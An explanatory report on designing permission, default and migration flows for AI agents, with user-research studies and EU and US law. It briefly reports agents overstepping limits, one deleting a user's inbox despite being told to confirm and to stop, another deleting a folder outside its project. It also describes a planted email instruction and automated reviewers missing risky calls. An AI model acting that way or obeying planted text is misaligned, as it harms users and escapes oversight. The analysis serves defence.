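Case reports can show how access leads to harm, but not how often. The Guardian reported that people had downloaded Muse 3 million times by late September. If one download in 100,000 had led to a leaked address, there would have been 30 cases. Newspapers might have covered only two or three of them, and might have covered the same number if there had been 3,000. Many victims would never learn that an agent was responsible.

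The extent of the harm from the Context.ai theft is also uncertain. Vercel says the compromise potentially affected hundreds of the app's users across many organisations. Vercel's own case became public, but it doesn't show whether the others were harmed.

The cases also can't show that broad grants cause more incidents than narrow ones. If 90% of users give an agent broad access, about 90% of incidents will involve broad access even if breadth makes no difference. Given the mechanism at Vercel, breadth very likely matters for stolen tokens, but estimating how much would require comparing the number of incidents per thousand broad grants with the number per thousand narrow grants among similar users.

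The closest thing to a count of risky actions comes from Anthropic, which had a model classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. About 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Most of these were presumably emails that someone intended to send, and some of the calls may have come from tests. The measure also would not capture some of the harm described above, because a thief can copy a password without changing anything that would need to be reversed.

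## How should a setup or migration flow be designed?

A maker choosing a default has to weigh two mistakes: giving access to people who don't want it and withholding it from people who do. Suppose a share *p* of users want Tern to send mail without asking. Someone who gets this access without wanting it loses *U* on average, and someone who wants it but goes without loses *M*. If everybody keeps the default, the average cost per user is:

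- *U*(1 − *p*) when the access is on by default;
- *Mp* when it is off by default.

Off is the better default when *U*(1 − *p*) exceeds *Mp*, where *p* is the share of users who want the access, *U* is the harm of giving it to a user who doesn't want it, and *M* is the harm of withholding it from one who does. If 30% of users want the access, off is better when *U* is more than 3/7 of *M*, so it can be the better default even when unwanted access is the less serious mistake. If 90% want it, off is better only when *U* exceeds 9*M*.

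In reality, only a share *s* of users keep the default. If those users want the same things on average as everyone else, both losses shrink by the same factor and the better default stays the same, so a maker can choose between on and off without knowing *s*.

The maker could also preselect nothing and make everyone choose. If deciding costs each person *D*, active choice beats both defaults when *D* is below the smaller of *U*(1 − *p*) and *Mp*, provided people choose what they want. Say unwanted access costs $20, missing access costs $10, deciding costs $1 and 30% of people want the access. The average cost per person is then $14 with the access on by default, $3 with it off by default and $1 with an active choice. But if one person in five picks the wrong option, active choice costs $4.40, which is more than leaving the access off. The two cost the same when about 12% of people pick the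 wrong option.

*U* has to include rare disasters. A one in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000 adds $5 to *U*. *M* may be much smaller than it looks, because people notice missing access as soon as a task fails. If Tern can ask for the access at that point, *M* falls to roughly the cost of answering one prompt. At 10 cents a prompt, leaving the access off is better once *U* exceeds 90 cents, even if 90% of users want the access.

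### When should people have to choose?

In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) developed a richer version of this calculation for workplace pensions. They also studied an American financial company that, until November 1997, required new employees to return a form within 30 days stating whether they wanted to join its 401(k) plan. The company had not planned this as an experiment. Only 5% of the employees ignored the form, although there was no penalty for doing so.

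The company then replaced the form with a phone number for people who wanted to enrol. Among employees who had to choose, enrolment three months after joining was 28 percentage points higher than among those hired a year later. They also settled almost immediately on savings rates that the later group took up to 30 months to reach. The two groups were similar in age and pay, but some or all of the difference may come from using paper instead of a phone.

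In the model, changing a setting takes more effort on some days than others. Waiting for an easier day can therefore be sensible, but people also procrastinate. Active choice works best when people want very different things and tend to put decisions off. A default works better when most people want the same thing, or when they know less about the subject than whoever sets the default.

Sometimes the best default suits only people at one end of the range, because everyone else will find it a poor fit and promptly change it. Being asked too often prompts users to change an agent's default, but being asked too rarely doesn't, so a maker who is unsure should err towards asking.

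For an agent, the model suggests that users should make some of the setup decisions and the maker should set defaults for others. Most people know whether they want an assistant to spend their money or read their personal mail, and their preferences differ, so the maker should ask them. The maker should set a cautious default for how long a token lasts, because few people know how long it should be. Carroll and colleagues recommend a similar division for pensions, in which employees choose how much to save but get a default investment fund.

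Active choice doesn't guarantee firm limits, since most people who set their own rules in Yan's experiment chose "ask". The design also has to make the agent's later questions easier to answer.

### Asking when a task first needs the access

Google's *Best Practices* recommends that an app request scopes only when a feature needs them. If a user refuses a scope, it recommends that the app disable the features that depend on it and ask again only in context, with a reason.

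Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built a system that requests an agent's access task by task:

1. The software reads each provider's documentation and records which operations every scope permits. If one scope permits everything another does and more, it counts as broader.
2. The agent starts with no access. When the user gives it a task, it submits a plan of the tool calls it wants to make.
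3. An optimisation program finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. By default, the cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits.
4. If the user hasn't granted those scopes, a prompt offers to allow them once, for the session or always, or to refuse.
5. Ordinary code checks each call against the granted scopes. The agent never holds the user's real credentials.

Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains a planted instruction to delete the email afterwards. If the agent follows the instruction, it adds a deletion to its plan, and MiniScope has to request permission to delete mail. This request gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong. MiniScope can't help if the agent already has all the access it needs to follow the planted instruction, for example if the instruction is to send a different reply.

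Zhu and colleagues also compared the access that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested in 2025 with the least access needed for all their advertised actions. Six connectors requested more than this minimum.

| Connector | Operations permitted | Operations permitted by the smallest sufficient scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
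| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

Across the six, 84 of the 215 permitted operations (39%) were unnecessary. ChatGPT's Gmail connector could change and delete mail, although at the time it was advertised only for reading mail. Its maker could have removed the extra access without showing users any more prompts.

Narrowing access further, to what each task needs, means users must answer more confirmation prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A language model generated the requests and simulated one of the users, so real people might see more or fewer prompts. MiniScope added only 1% to 6% to the running time.

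Requesting access step by step seems to produce narrow grants. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested 23,448 generated workflows on Google's services. In about 99% of them, an agent that acquired scopes one step at a time ended up with no more than the smallest grant that would cover the whole workflow.

WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes how implementation can still go wrong. An agent client replaced its old scopes each time it requested new ones, instead of adding to them, so it kept losing access it needed and requesting it again in an endless loop.

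### Approvals with stated limits

People might see fewer prompts if software could reuse an approval safely. *Options, Not Clicks*, published in May 2026, describes ConLeash, which sits between an agent and its MCP tools. For each call, it identifies the data's source, destination and sensitivity, and what the call will change. The user can approve similar calls within a stated limit, such as searches inside one project folder. Later calls within that limit run automatically, and calls outside it trigger a new prompt.

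ConLeash avoids much of the guesswork in turning a single approval into a general rule by letting the user choose from several options for how broad the rule should be.

Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts that let them allow a tool once or always. They gave a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. ConLeash's approvals all had limits rather than covering whole tools, which makes the higher rate less worrying. These approvals spared participants a prompt for 41.9% of tool calls, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash.

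The study was short, and many participants used agents daily, so it can't show whether people would still choose sensible limits after months of use. Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. With ConLeash, the same habit might lead them to pick the widest option every time.

ConLeash is also slow. A language model takes 4.69 seconds to classify each call, which would add more than two minutes to a task with 30 calls. Doing this work in advance could remove most of the delay.

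### Reading first, acting later

Separate permissions for reading and acting let someone try an agent before trusting it to change anything. *More granular Google Account permissions with Google OAuth and APIs* (Dawes, 2018) announced that Google would show each permission in its own dialog, so people could grant some and refuse others. An agent's maker could go further and request only read access for a trial period. Tern might spend two weeks drafting replies and listing the changes it would have made, and Ruth could then decide which of those changes it may make by itself.

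There is little direct evidence on read-only trials for agents, but developers at Zup voluntarily did something similar, loosening an agent's settings once they had seen it work. The main drawback is that Tern would be less useful for two weeks, and some users would give up on it. The trial should end by asking Ruth whether to grant full access, because granting it unless she objected would only delay a permissive default.

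Read access can do harm too, because once an agent's maker has seen a user's bank statement, that can't be undone. A read-only scope also isn't always the narrowest choice. Xu describes an agent that needs to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One sufficient scope permits 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. Another is read-only but permits 565 operations across 27 services. Neither scope contains the other, so which is safer depends on whether the user is more worried about damage or leaks.

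This problem affected 3.2% of Xu's tasks for Google's services and about 30% of those for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the companies' permission tables, so the rates for real users may differ. MiniScope would settle such cases by counting operations, but that is only one reasonable measure of risk.

Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. A company administrator could probably use that comparison, but Ruth would need a plainer question, such as whether Tern should be able to see more or change more.

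The agent's model can't be relied on to choose among grants. When Xu offered six leading models a mix of grants, for 22% of their choices another available option was at least as good on each of four risk measures.

### Expiry dates and reviews

MiniScope discards permissions at the end of a session unless the user has chosen "Always allow". This works well for a single task, but Tern's morning mail check needs access that lasts. If Ruth had five grants that each expired after 30 days, she would get about 60 renewal requests a year. If they expired after 90 days, she would get about 20 and be more likely to keep reading them.

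If access expires after a period of inactivity, that period should be based on Ruth's activity rather than Tern's, because the morning mail check keeps Tern's token active. Access could end 60 days after she last opened Tern or answered one of its messages. This might stop a useful background task while she is on leave, so Tern should warn her first and make it easy to resume.

Even a short expiry period leaves time for a serious mistake. *MCP*, published by WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, describes an agent that deletes a production database using a token that is still valid three hours after its user granted permission. MCP has no standard way for a service to require a person to confirm the action first.

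A periodic review asks people which grants they still want. A reminder email would probably achieve little. Carroll and colleagues looked at a retirement-saving survey that a company mailed to employees who hadn't joined its pension plan. Of the 123 who answered, and so had thought about the subject, 3.3% enrolled within four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't answer. The 3.3% is only about four people, but there is no sign that the reminder helped.

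Carroll and colleagues suggest making employees outside the plan choose again every year. For agents, a yearly screen could list each grant with the date Tern last used it and equally prominent buttons to keep or remove it. Grants the user ignores should lapse after a warning, because otherwise the review would protect only users who already pay attention. This is a modest safeguard, since many users will press "Keep" without thinking.

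### Equal buttons and firm limits

The easiest of these changes for users is to put the option to refuse on the same page as the option to accept, at the same size and with no extra clicks. The consent notice experiments suggest it would also have a large effect. Makers would lose some acceptances, including a few from people who would have benefited. The agent should also keep working after a user refuses. If Ruth declines calendar access, Tern should go on answering mail instead of ending the setup.

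Accepting should be harder than refusing when an action can't be undone. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends that a person review high-risk actions that change something, and warns developers not to skip this review just because it adds delay. The total delay may be small, since fewer than one in a hundred of the tool calls Anthropic classified appeared irreversible. That share would be higher for an assistant that sends a lot of mail.

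Software has to enforce these limits. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

ConLeash turns a user's written limit into a rule that no later approval can override. In its user study, it correctly enforced 45 of 48 limits. The failures came from vague instructions such as "don't touch my photos". When an instruction is too vague to apply, the software should tell the user and suggest a more precise one.

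Claude Code has a similar category for sending code or secrets to outsiders. Anthropic designed the automated reviewer never to approve these actions, so a user who wants to take one must leave automated review or run the command themselves.

Payments need limits on the details of each transaction as well as the type of action. Sharma and colleagues propose authorising the exact operations a task implies, including the recipient and the amount. In tests, their system allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. For purchases, Ruth could get much of the same protection from a confirmation that shows the shop and the price, if the payment software blocks any other charge.

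### Rules for migration

Consent to an old product shouldn't cover new powers. Tern's maker should ask Omar before letting Tern delete mail unsupervised, and keep his old setting if he doesn't answer. This is expensive for the maker, which has to support both versions for a while, and some users will miss out on an improvement they would have liked.

The rule doesn't need to apply to changes that only narrow an agent's access. Vercel was right to make "sensitive" the default for new variables without waiting for every customer to agree. Claude Code's move to automated review is harder to judge because it tightened review for some users and loosened it for others. Anthropic could have automatically switched the users who had turned prompts off, and asked everyone else before switching them.

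A new version shouldn't inherit broad old permissions either. Anthropic already sets such permissions aside when Claude Code enters automated review. An import screen could do the same, then list the broad rules it left out and let the user restore them one at a time. It should carry over every prohibition, because a user who forbade an action has no reason to expect the new version to allow it.

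Switching back should be as easy as the original change, and it should restore the old permissions along with the old interface. If a single notice moved Omar to automated review, that notice should include one button that permanently moves him back.

Makers should also check whether a redesign has removed a decision by accident. The company that Carroll and colleagues studied replaced its paper forms for convenience, and nobody there expected the change to affect who saved. A maker that merges two setup screens could drop a question in the same way.

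### Does friction make people less safe?

Most of these proposals add questions or delays, and people who tire of them may switch protection off altogether, as many Claude Code users did. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted automated review because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to switch protection off too. Automated review also blocked far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. On this view, a maker that cares about safety should ask users fewer questions and have a model check instead.

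This is a good argument against asking a person to approve every action. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend towards either frequent prompts or automated review that users can barely see into or control. Of these two extremes, automated review is probably safer for most people.

But the argument is about who reviews an agent's actions, and it doesn't settle how much access the agent should have. Any reviewer misses some dangerous actions, and the damage from those actions depends on the agent's access. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, points out that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons. Someone who steals a token can also use it without going through the agent, as probably happened at Vercel, so the agent's reviewer never sees those actions.

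ConLeash's developers collected 50 real work sessions from six programmers and found 291 calls that went beyond what the user had authorised. ConLeash flagged 95.5% of them, while Claude Code's automated review stopped 2.1%. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. Automated review allowed the deletion because it counted as an ordinary local file operation.

Automated review is meant to stop actions that look dangerous in themselves, and the test doesn't show that it does this badly. ConLeash's developers chose what counted as a crossing, and many of the 291 calls may have been harmless. If ConLeash had asked about every crossing it flagged, it would have interrupted the programmers about once every five calls, often enough to bring the fatigue back.

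Limits on what an agent can access can cause fatigue too. Anthropic describes a sandbox as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. The best limits are therefore ones people rarely notice, such as leaving out scopes that no feature uses. A maker can combine these limits with automated review for routine work and prompt users only for new kinds of access and irreversible actions.

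### Ruth's setup, redesigned

The redesigned version of Tern asks for less on the first day and explains each later request when a task calls for it.

| Screen | First version | Redesigned version | What Ruth gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work sign-in | Tern can use the project tracker with Ruth's role | Tern has its own identity and can only read orders; a notice says who approved this | She updates the tracker herself |
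| Folder | All of Documents, with deletion | One new folder, where Tern keeps the earlier version of any file it changes | She moves files into the folder |
| OAuth screen | All mail, calendar and cloud files | Reading mail for two weeks; Tern requests anything else when a task needs it | Tern can't send mail at first |
| Browser import | Passwords, cookies, history and bookmarks | Bookmarks only | She connects supplier sites one by one |
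| Payment card | Saved, with no limit | Not saved until her first order; she confirms each shop and price | One confirmation per order |
| Permission mode | Automated review for everything | Automated review for reversible actions; Tern asks before permanent deletions, purchases and mail to new recipients | Some extra prompts |

The sign-in screen depends on Ruth's employer as well as Tern's maker. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without its own managed identity and narrowly limited roles can read or change more sensitive data than anyone intended. If Tern acts under its own identity, the administrator can also remove its access without affecting Ruth's.

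Automated review remains the default because Ruth has no good way to judge how accurate a reviewer is, and because Tern's narrower access makes its mistakes less harmful. The flow does ask her to actively choose whether Tern may ever spend money, a question she can answer without technical knowledge.

These changes wouldn't give her too many prompts. Tern's mail checks would still run under one grant. If she ordered fabric samples twice a month, she would confirm 24 purchases a year. If she didn't use Tern for 60 days, all her grants would end after a warning.

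If Tern's maker later wanted to let it delete mail permanently, Ruth and Omar would each see a question, and their settings would not change until they answered.

The largest remaining risk is access to the mailbox. Ruth wants help only with supplier emails, but the provider's read-only scope covers all her mail. Tern could promise to ignore the rest or filter it out in software, but anyone who stole the token could still read all her mail. Only the mail provider can fix that, by offering a scope for a single folder or a list of senders.

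## What does the law require of these flows?

Tern's maker could adopt most of Ruth's redesigned setup voluntarily, but European Union law already requires parts of it. These requirements come from privacy law, which covers what companies do with people's data, and consumer law, which covers how they treat customers. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules before AI agents existed, so applying them to a setup screen takes some interpretation.

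Consumer law protects people acting outside their work, and Ruth installed Tern for her job. Suppose she lives in France and also installs Tern at home for her family's mail. Privacy law protects her for both uses, but most consumer rules protect her only for the home use.

### When does a click count as consent?

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is one of six. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes, expressed by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 requires the company to be able to prove consent, keep the request separate from other matters, and make withdrawing as easy as consenting. If a company makes people consent to data use that a service doesn't need before they can use it, that counts heavily against the consent being freely given.

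Ruth's click on Allow isn't necessarily consent in this sense. Another legal basis covers data use that is necessary for a contract. In a 2023 ruling on Meta, the EU's highest court read "necessary" to mean objectively indispensable to something integral to the contract. Reading the mail Ruth wants answered should pass this test, since Tern can't answer it otherwise, but copying every password in her browser probably wouldn't. A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent for reading information stored on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service they asked for. Tern's browser import therefore almost certainly needs consent.

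In its *Planet49* ruling of October 2019, the same court held that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked isn't consent, partly because nobody can tell whether the person even read the text beside it. Planet49 ran an online lottery in Germany, and its entry form had a pre-ticked box that allowed tracking cookies. An import screen with "saved passwords" already ticked would have the same defect.

Preselecting a permission mode, by contrast, doesn't invalidate any consent, because Tern may read the same mail on the same legal basis in any mode. The evidence on defaults applies most directly to settings like this one, which the rules on consent mostly don't cover.

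The closest precedent for an agent's setup flow is the €50 million fine that the French privacy regulator, the CNIL, imposed on Google in January 2019. It concerned how people created a Google account while setting up an Android phone. The box for personalised advertising was already ticked, behind a "More options" button. To create the account, people also had to agree to all the data uses in Google's privacy policy together. The CNIL found that this consent was neither specific nor unambiguous. It also found that people were poorly informed, because Google had spread the details over several documents, some of them five or six steps away. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020.

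The manipulative version of Tern's setup, with its large "Set up everything" button and five preselected items, has much the same faults. The mail grant is easier to defend legally than the other items because Ruth sees the provider's own list of scopes and approves it with a separate click.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, also finalised guidelines on deceptive design in 2023. Several of the patterns it names match Tern's manipulative version. Asking again every Monday is "continuous prompting", eight clicks to refuse is "longer than necessary", and switching on the most intrusive option in advance is "deceptive snugness". The Board wrote the guidelines for social media and they aren't legally binding, but they interpret GDPR articles that also apply to Tern's maker.

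### Data protection by default

Article 25 of the GDPR applies whichever legal basis a company uses. By default, a company may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data the company collects, what it does with that data, how long it stores it and who can access it.

This is the strongest existing argument for a narrow setup. If Tern's purpose is to answer supplier emails, a default that also indexes Ruth's calendar and ten years of cloud files is hard to defend. The surplus scopes that Zhu and colleagues found in connectors are less clear, because holding an unused permission to delete emails arguably doesn't count as processing, though deleting one does. A regulator might do better to rely on the GDPR's security rules, because an unnecessarily broad token does more damage if stolen.

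The maximum fine is also lower for bad defaults (€10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher) than for invalid consent (€20 million or 4%, whichever is higher).

The Digital Services Act contains a more general ban, but it would hardly affect Tern. Its Article 25 (a different Article 25) forbids online platforms to deceive or manipulate users through their interfaces. A platform is a service that stores its users' content and shows it to the public, such as a social network or a marketplace. An assistant that works in a private mailbox doesn't fit that description. The article also excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's main consumer directive already covers, so it doesn't apply to most privacy and sales screens. In December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined X €120 million, partly under this article, but the deceptive design was the blue checkmark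 on paid accounts.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed on 11 November 2026, would fill part of this gap. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each EU country had to write into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly across the EU. It would cover any company that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the company is based. Before it becomes law, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on it, and they may change it.

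Article 10 would ban interfaces designed "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or to materially distort their economic behaviour in some other way. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording closely follows the Digital Services Act but applies to every trader with an online interface. Article 10 would therefore cover Tern's setup screens when Ruth uses them at home.

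An annex also lists ten designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) says they include fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, adds false claims of low stock, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. The Commission could extend the list without a new law.

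Blacklisting a design makes enforcement easier because a regulator only has to show that a company used it, not that it affected anyone's decision. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that consumer law often prohibits these designs already, but that requiring regulators to prove unfairness through complex assessments has done little to stop them.

Much of Tern's manipulative version would be illegal under the proposal, but preselected access and forced migration would mostly depend on the general ban.

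| Design | Closest rule in the proposal | Would it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing takes eight clicks, accepting takes one | Blacklist: complicated refusal | Very likely |
| Tern asks again every Monday | Blacklist: repeated attempts to reverse a decision | Very likely |
| A paid extra is ticked in advance | Blacklist: pre-ticked add-ons | Yes |
| Automated review is preselected | General ban | Only if the screen misleads people or materially distorts their behaviour |
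| A free trial of an agent becomes a paid plan | Rule on free trials | Yes, unless the user actively accepts |
| The maker moves existing users to a free agent | General ban | Unclear |

The ban on pre-ticked add-ons probably doesn't cover a preselected permission, because an add-on is something people buy. EU law already lets buyers reclaim money for extras that a seller ticked for them. To apply the general ban to permissions, a regulator would have to argue that accepting one is economic behaviour. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal explicitly treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". This gives the argument some support, because finishing the setup of an agent should then count as one too. A company's own tests could then be damaging evidence, for example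 if they showed that most users didn't know their agent acted without asking.

For migrations, an existing law may be more useful than the proposal. Under Article 19 of the EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services, a company may change a service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised only if the contract allows this and gives a valid reason. The company must tell consumers clearly and charge them nothing extra for the change. If the change makes the service noticeably worse for someone, that person can leave without charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost. An upgrade like the one to Alexa+, with a way back to the old assistant, could satisfy these conditions. The rules mainly protect people from a worse product, and do much less for someone whose new assistant works well but can do more than they wanted.

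### Fines, agents and reactions

Under the proposal, the Commission could investigate large cross-border infringements and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For coordinated cross-border cases handled by national authorities, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. A company with a turnover of €10 billion, including €2 billion from those countries, could be fined up to €600 million by the Commission, or up to €80 million by national authorities if their maximum were set at 4%. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short for redesigning so many websites and apps.

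The proposal also has rules on AI agents that shop for people. In *Digitalregeln* (2026), by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, the law professor Christoph Busch explains that the rules are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. His earlier recommendations went further. According to *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, they included standard software interfaces through which agents could buy, cancel and withdraw, with built-in confirmation.

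As Busch describes them, the rules would apply when Tern orders a birthday present for Ruth's sister but not when it reads or deletes the sister's emails. They would therefore not cover most of the access in Ruth's setup. Only her payment card is mainly for buying things, though Tern could also shop using the passwords in her browser.

Busch supports the proposal as the largest reform of European consumer law in 20 years. So does the European consumer federation BEUC, in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026). But a lawyer for the German association of online retailers complains in APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026) that vague terms create new legal uncertainty. Press publishers call the proposal a "dangerous restriction", according to epd medien's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

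The criticism most relevant to agents is that the proposal lets companies leave features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling, on by default. Companies must provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience, as Domínguez de Olazábal reports. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen defended the choice by saying that many adults like such features, for example the streaks in language apps. In Ströbele Romero (2026), *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, the MEP Katarina Barley objects that the choice leaves users to protect themselves, and her colleague Kim van Sparrentak expects a new "stupid cookie banner".

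Virkkunen has a point, since people who enjoy a feature lose something when it is off. But the experiments on defaults suggest that many people who don't want the feature will never turn it off. If EU lawmakers later regulate agents' permissions, they will face the same choice, though unwanted access to a bank account can do far more harm than a streak feature.

### American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its main tool is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

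The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied these tests to defaults. In 2022 it alleged that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had acted unfairly by leaving voice and text chat on by default for children and teenagers, some of whom were harassed. Epic settled and had to turn chat off by default for them. In a similar case about agents, the hardest part would be showing that users couldn't reasonably have avoided the harm, because the company could answer that they could have changed the setting.

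The case against Vizio is a better precedent for migration. The FTC alleged in 2017 that Vizio's televisions recorded what people watched, and that the company had remotely installed the tracking software on sets people already owned. Vizio paid $2.2 million to settle with the FTC and New Jersey, and had to get express consent for such collection. In 2024 the FTC also warned that quietly changing a privacy policy to allow new uses of data, such as AI training, could be unfair or deceptive. Omar could make a similar complaint about Tern, but he would have to argue that changing who reviews Tern's actions matters as much as changing what data it collects.

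In the largest case about a sign-up flow, the FTC sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent. At checkout, the button to join Prime was prominent, while the option to buy without joining was harder to find. Cancelling took members through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, in a process Amazon's staff called "Iliad" after Homer's long epic.

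The case against Amazon relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. For subscriptions that renew until the customer cancels, this law requires sellers to disclose the terms before taking billing details, get express informed consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. Just before the trial in September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the disclosure rule.

Amazon then settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Under the original terms, since revised, it would pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. An estimated 35 million customers were affected. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime, and could no longer label it "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

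The settlement would be a useful model for Tern's refusal buttons, but the 2010 law behind it covers recurring charges. The law would apply if a misleading button enrolled Ruth in a $20 monthly plan, but not if the same button gave Tern access to her whole mailbox at no charge. In that case, the FTC would have to rely on Section 5, under which a first violation carries much lower financial risk.

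Under California's privacy law, agreement obtained through dark patterns isn't consent, and Colorado and Connecticut have similar rules. California's regulations also prohibit making the path to a more private option longer or harder than the path to a less private one. In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because its website let people accept cookies in one step but required two steps to refuse them.

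The provisions in these laws that void consent have limited effect. California lets companies use most data until a consumer objects, so they often don't need consent. Colorado requires consent for sensitive data, such as health information, but its law excludes people acting as employees. Even if a court held that Ruth's agreement to Tern's data use was invalid, Tern's token would keep working until someone revoked it.

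At the federal level, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a registry of trusted AI agents, which would have to act as fiduciaries, putting their clients' interests ahead of their own, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). A fiduciary duty might work better than more rules about screens, because it would continue after setup. A maker that preselected broad access mainly to collect training data would have trouble defending that choice as serving the user.

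### What regulators said about agents in 2026

Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, stressed in a January 2026 report on AI agents that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they develop or deploy use data. The risks it listed include purposes set too broadly so that an agent can take on open-ended tasks, and agents using more personal information than a task needs. Both risks apply to Tern's first setup. "Help with your work" is a convenient purpose for Tern's maker because almost any data might help, but it's probably too vague for British or EU law, which requires specific purposes. The report is an early view of the technology and doesn't specify which scopes makers may request on the first screen.

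In March 2026 the CMA, Britain's consumer regulator, told businesses that they are as responsible for what their AI agents do as for what their staff do. That advice is for companies that use agents to deal with customers, such as a shop with an automated refunds desk. It helps Ruth if a shop's agent misleads her, but it helps her less if her own agent does something she didn't want. The CMA can enforce consumer law itself and fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

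### Consent to data use isn't authority to act

Privacy law mostly governs whether a company may use someone's data. People who use an agent also need to know what it may do in their name and whether the result binds them. *Digital Fairness Act*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, argues that current law can't resolve the questions this raises about consent, contracts and liability.

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows software agents to form contracts even if no person was aware of what they did. If Tern accepts a supplier's offer, Ruth's employer may well be bound. The law is much less clear about overreach, such as when Tern accepts an offer that nobody wanted.

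Banking rules could leave users liable when an agent overspends. Under the federal rules on electronic transfers, a bank must normally cover most of an unauthorised payment. But the official commentary makes customers fully liable if they give someone else the means to use the account and that person goes beyond what they allowed, until they tell the bank to stop. Regulators had family members and co-workers in mind. If a court treated Tern's maker as such a person, Ruth would bear the loss when Tern paid $499 instead of $100.

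EU payment law deals with this problem more directly. When someone pays online, the bank must usually link their approval to a specific amount and recipient, so a changed payment needs a new approval. Exceptions include small payments and charges that a shop initiates under an earlier agreement. Sharma and colleagues propose something similar for agents, and the payment rule shows that an approval limited to one transaction is practical on a large scale. No equivalent rule exists for sending an email or deleting a file.

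An agent may also need permission from the service it accesses, even when the user has agreed. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent in its Comet browser out of customers' Amazon accounts. The judge found strong evidence that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold the same month. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are also moving to keep agents out of customers' accounts, and that lawyers expect litigation. Banks and shops have good security reasons for blocking agents, but they also have a commercial interest in deciding whose agent can reach their customers.

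### Other people's messages

A mailbox contains messages from people who never saw the setup screen. If 600 people have written to Ruth, her click lets Tern read all their messages, including anything they told her in confidence.

In the Cambridge Analytica case, about 270,000 people installed a Facebook personality quiz that also collected data on their friends, and the political consultancy obtained information on up to 87 million people. The FTC's $5 billion settlement with Facebook in 2019 dealt partly with this kind of sharing, but on the ground that Facebook had misled users about their privacy settings. The FTC would have found it much harder to punish a company that had disclosed the sharing honestly.

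The GDPR exempts people who handle data for purely personal purposes, so Ruth doesn't violate it by letting Tern read her family's mail at home. Tern's maker isn't exempt, and it can't rely on Ruth's consent to process her correspondents' data. It would probably have to show that its legitimate interest in providing the service outweighs their interests.

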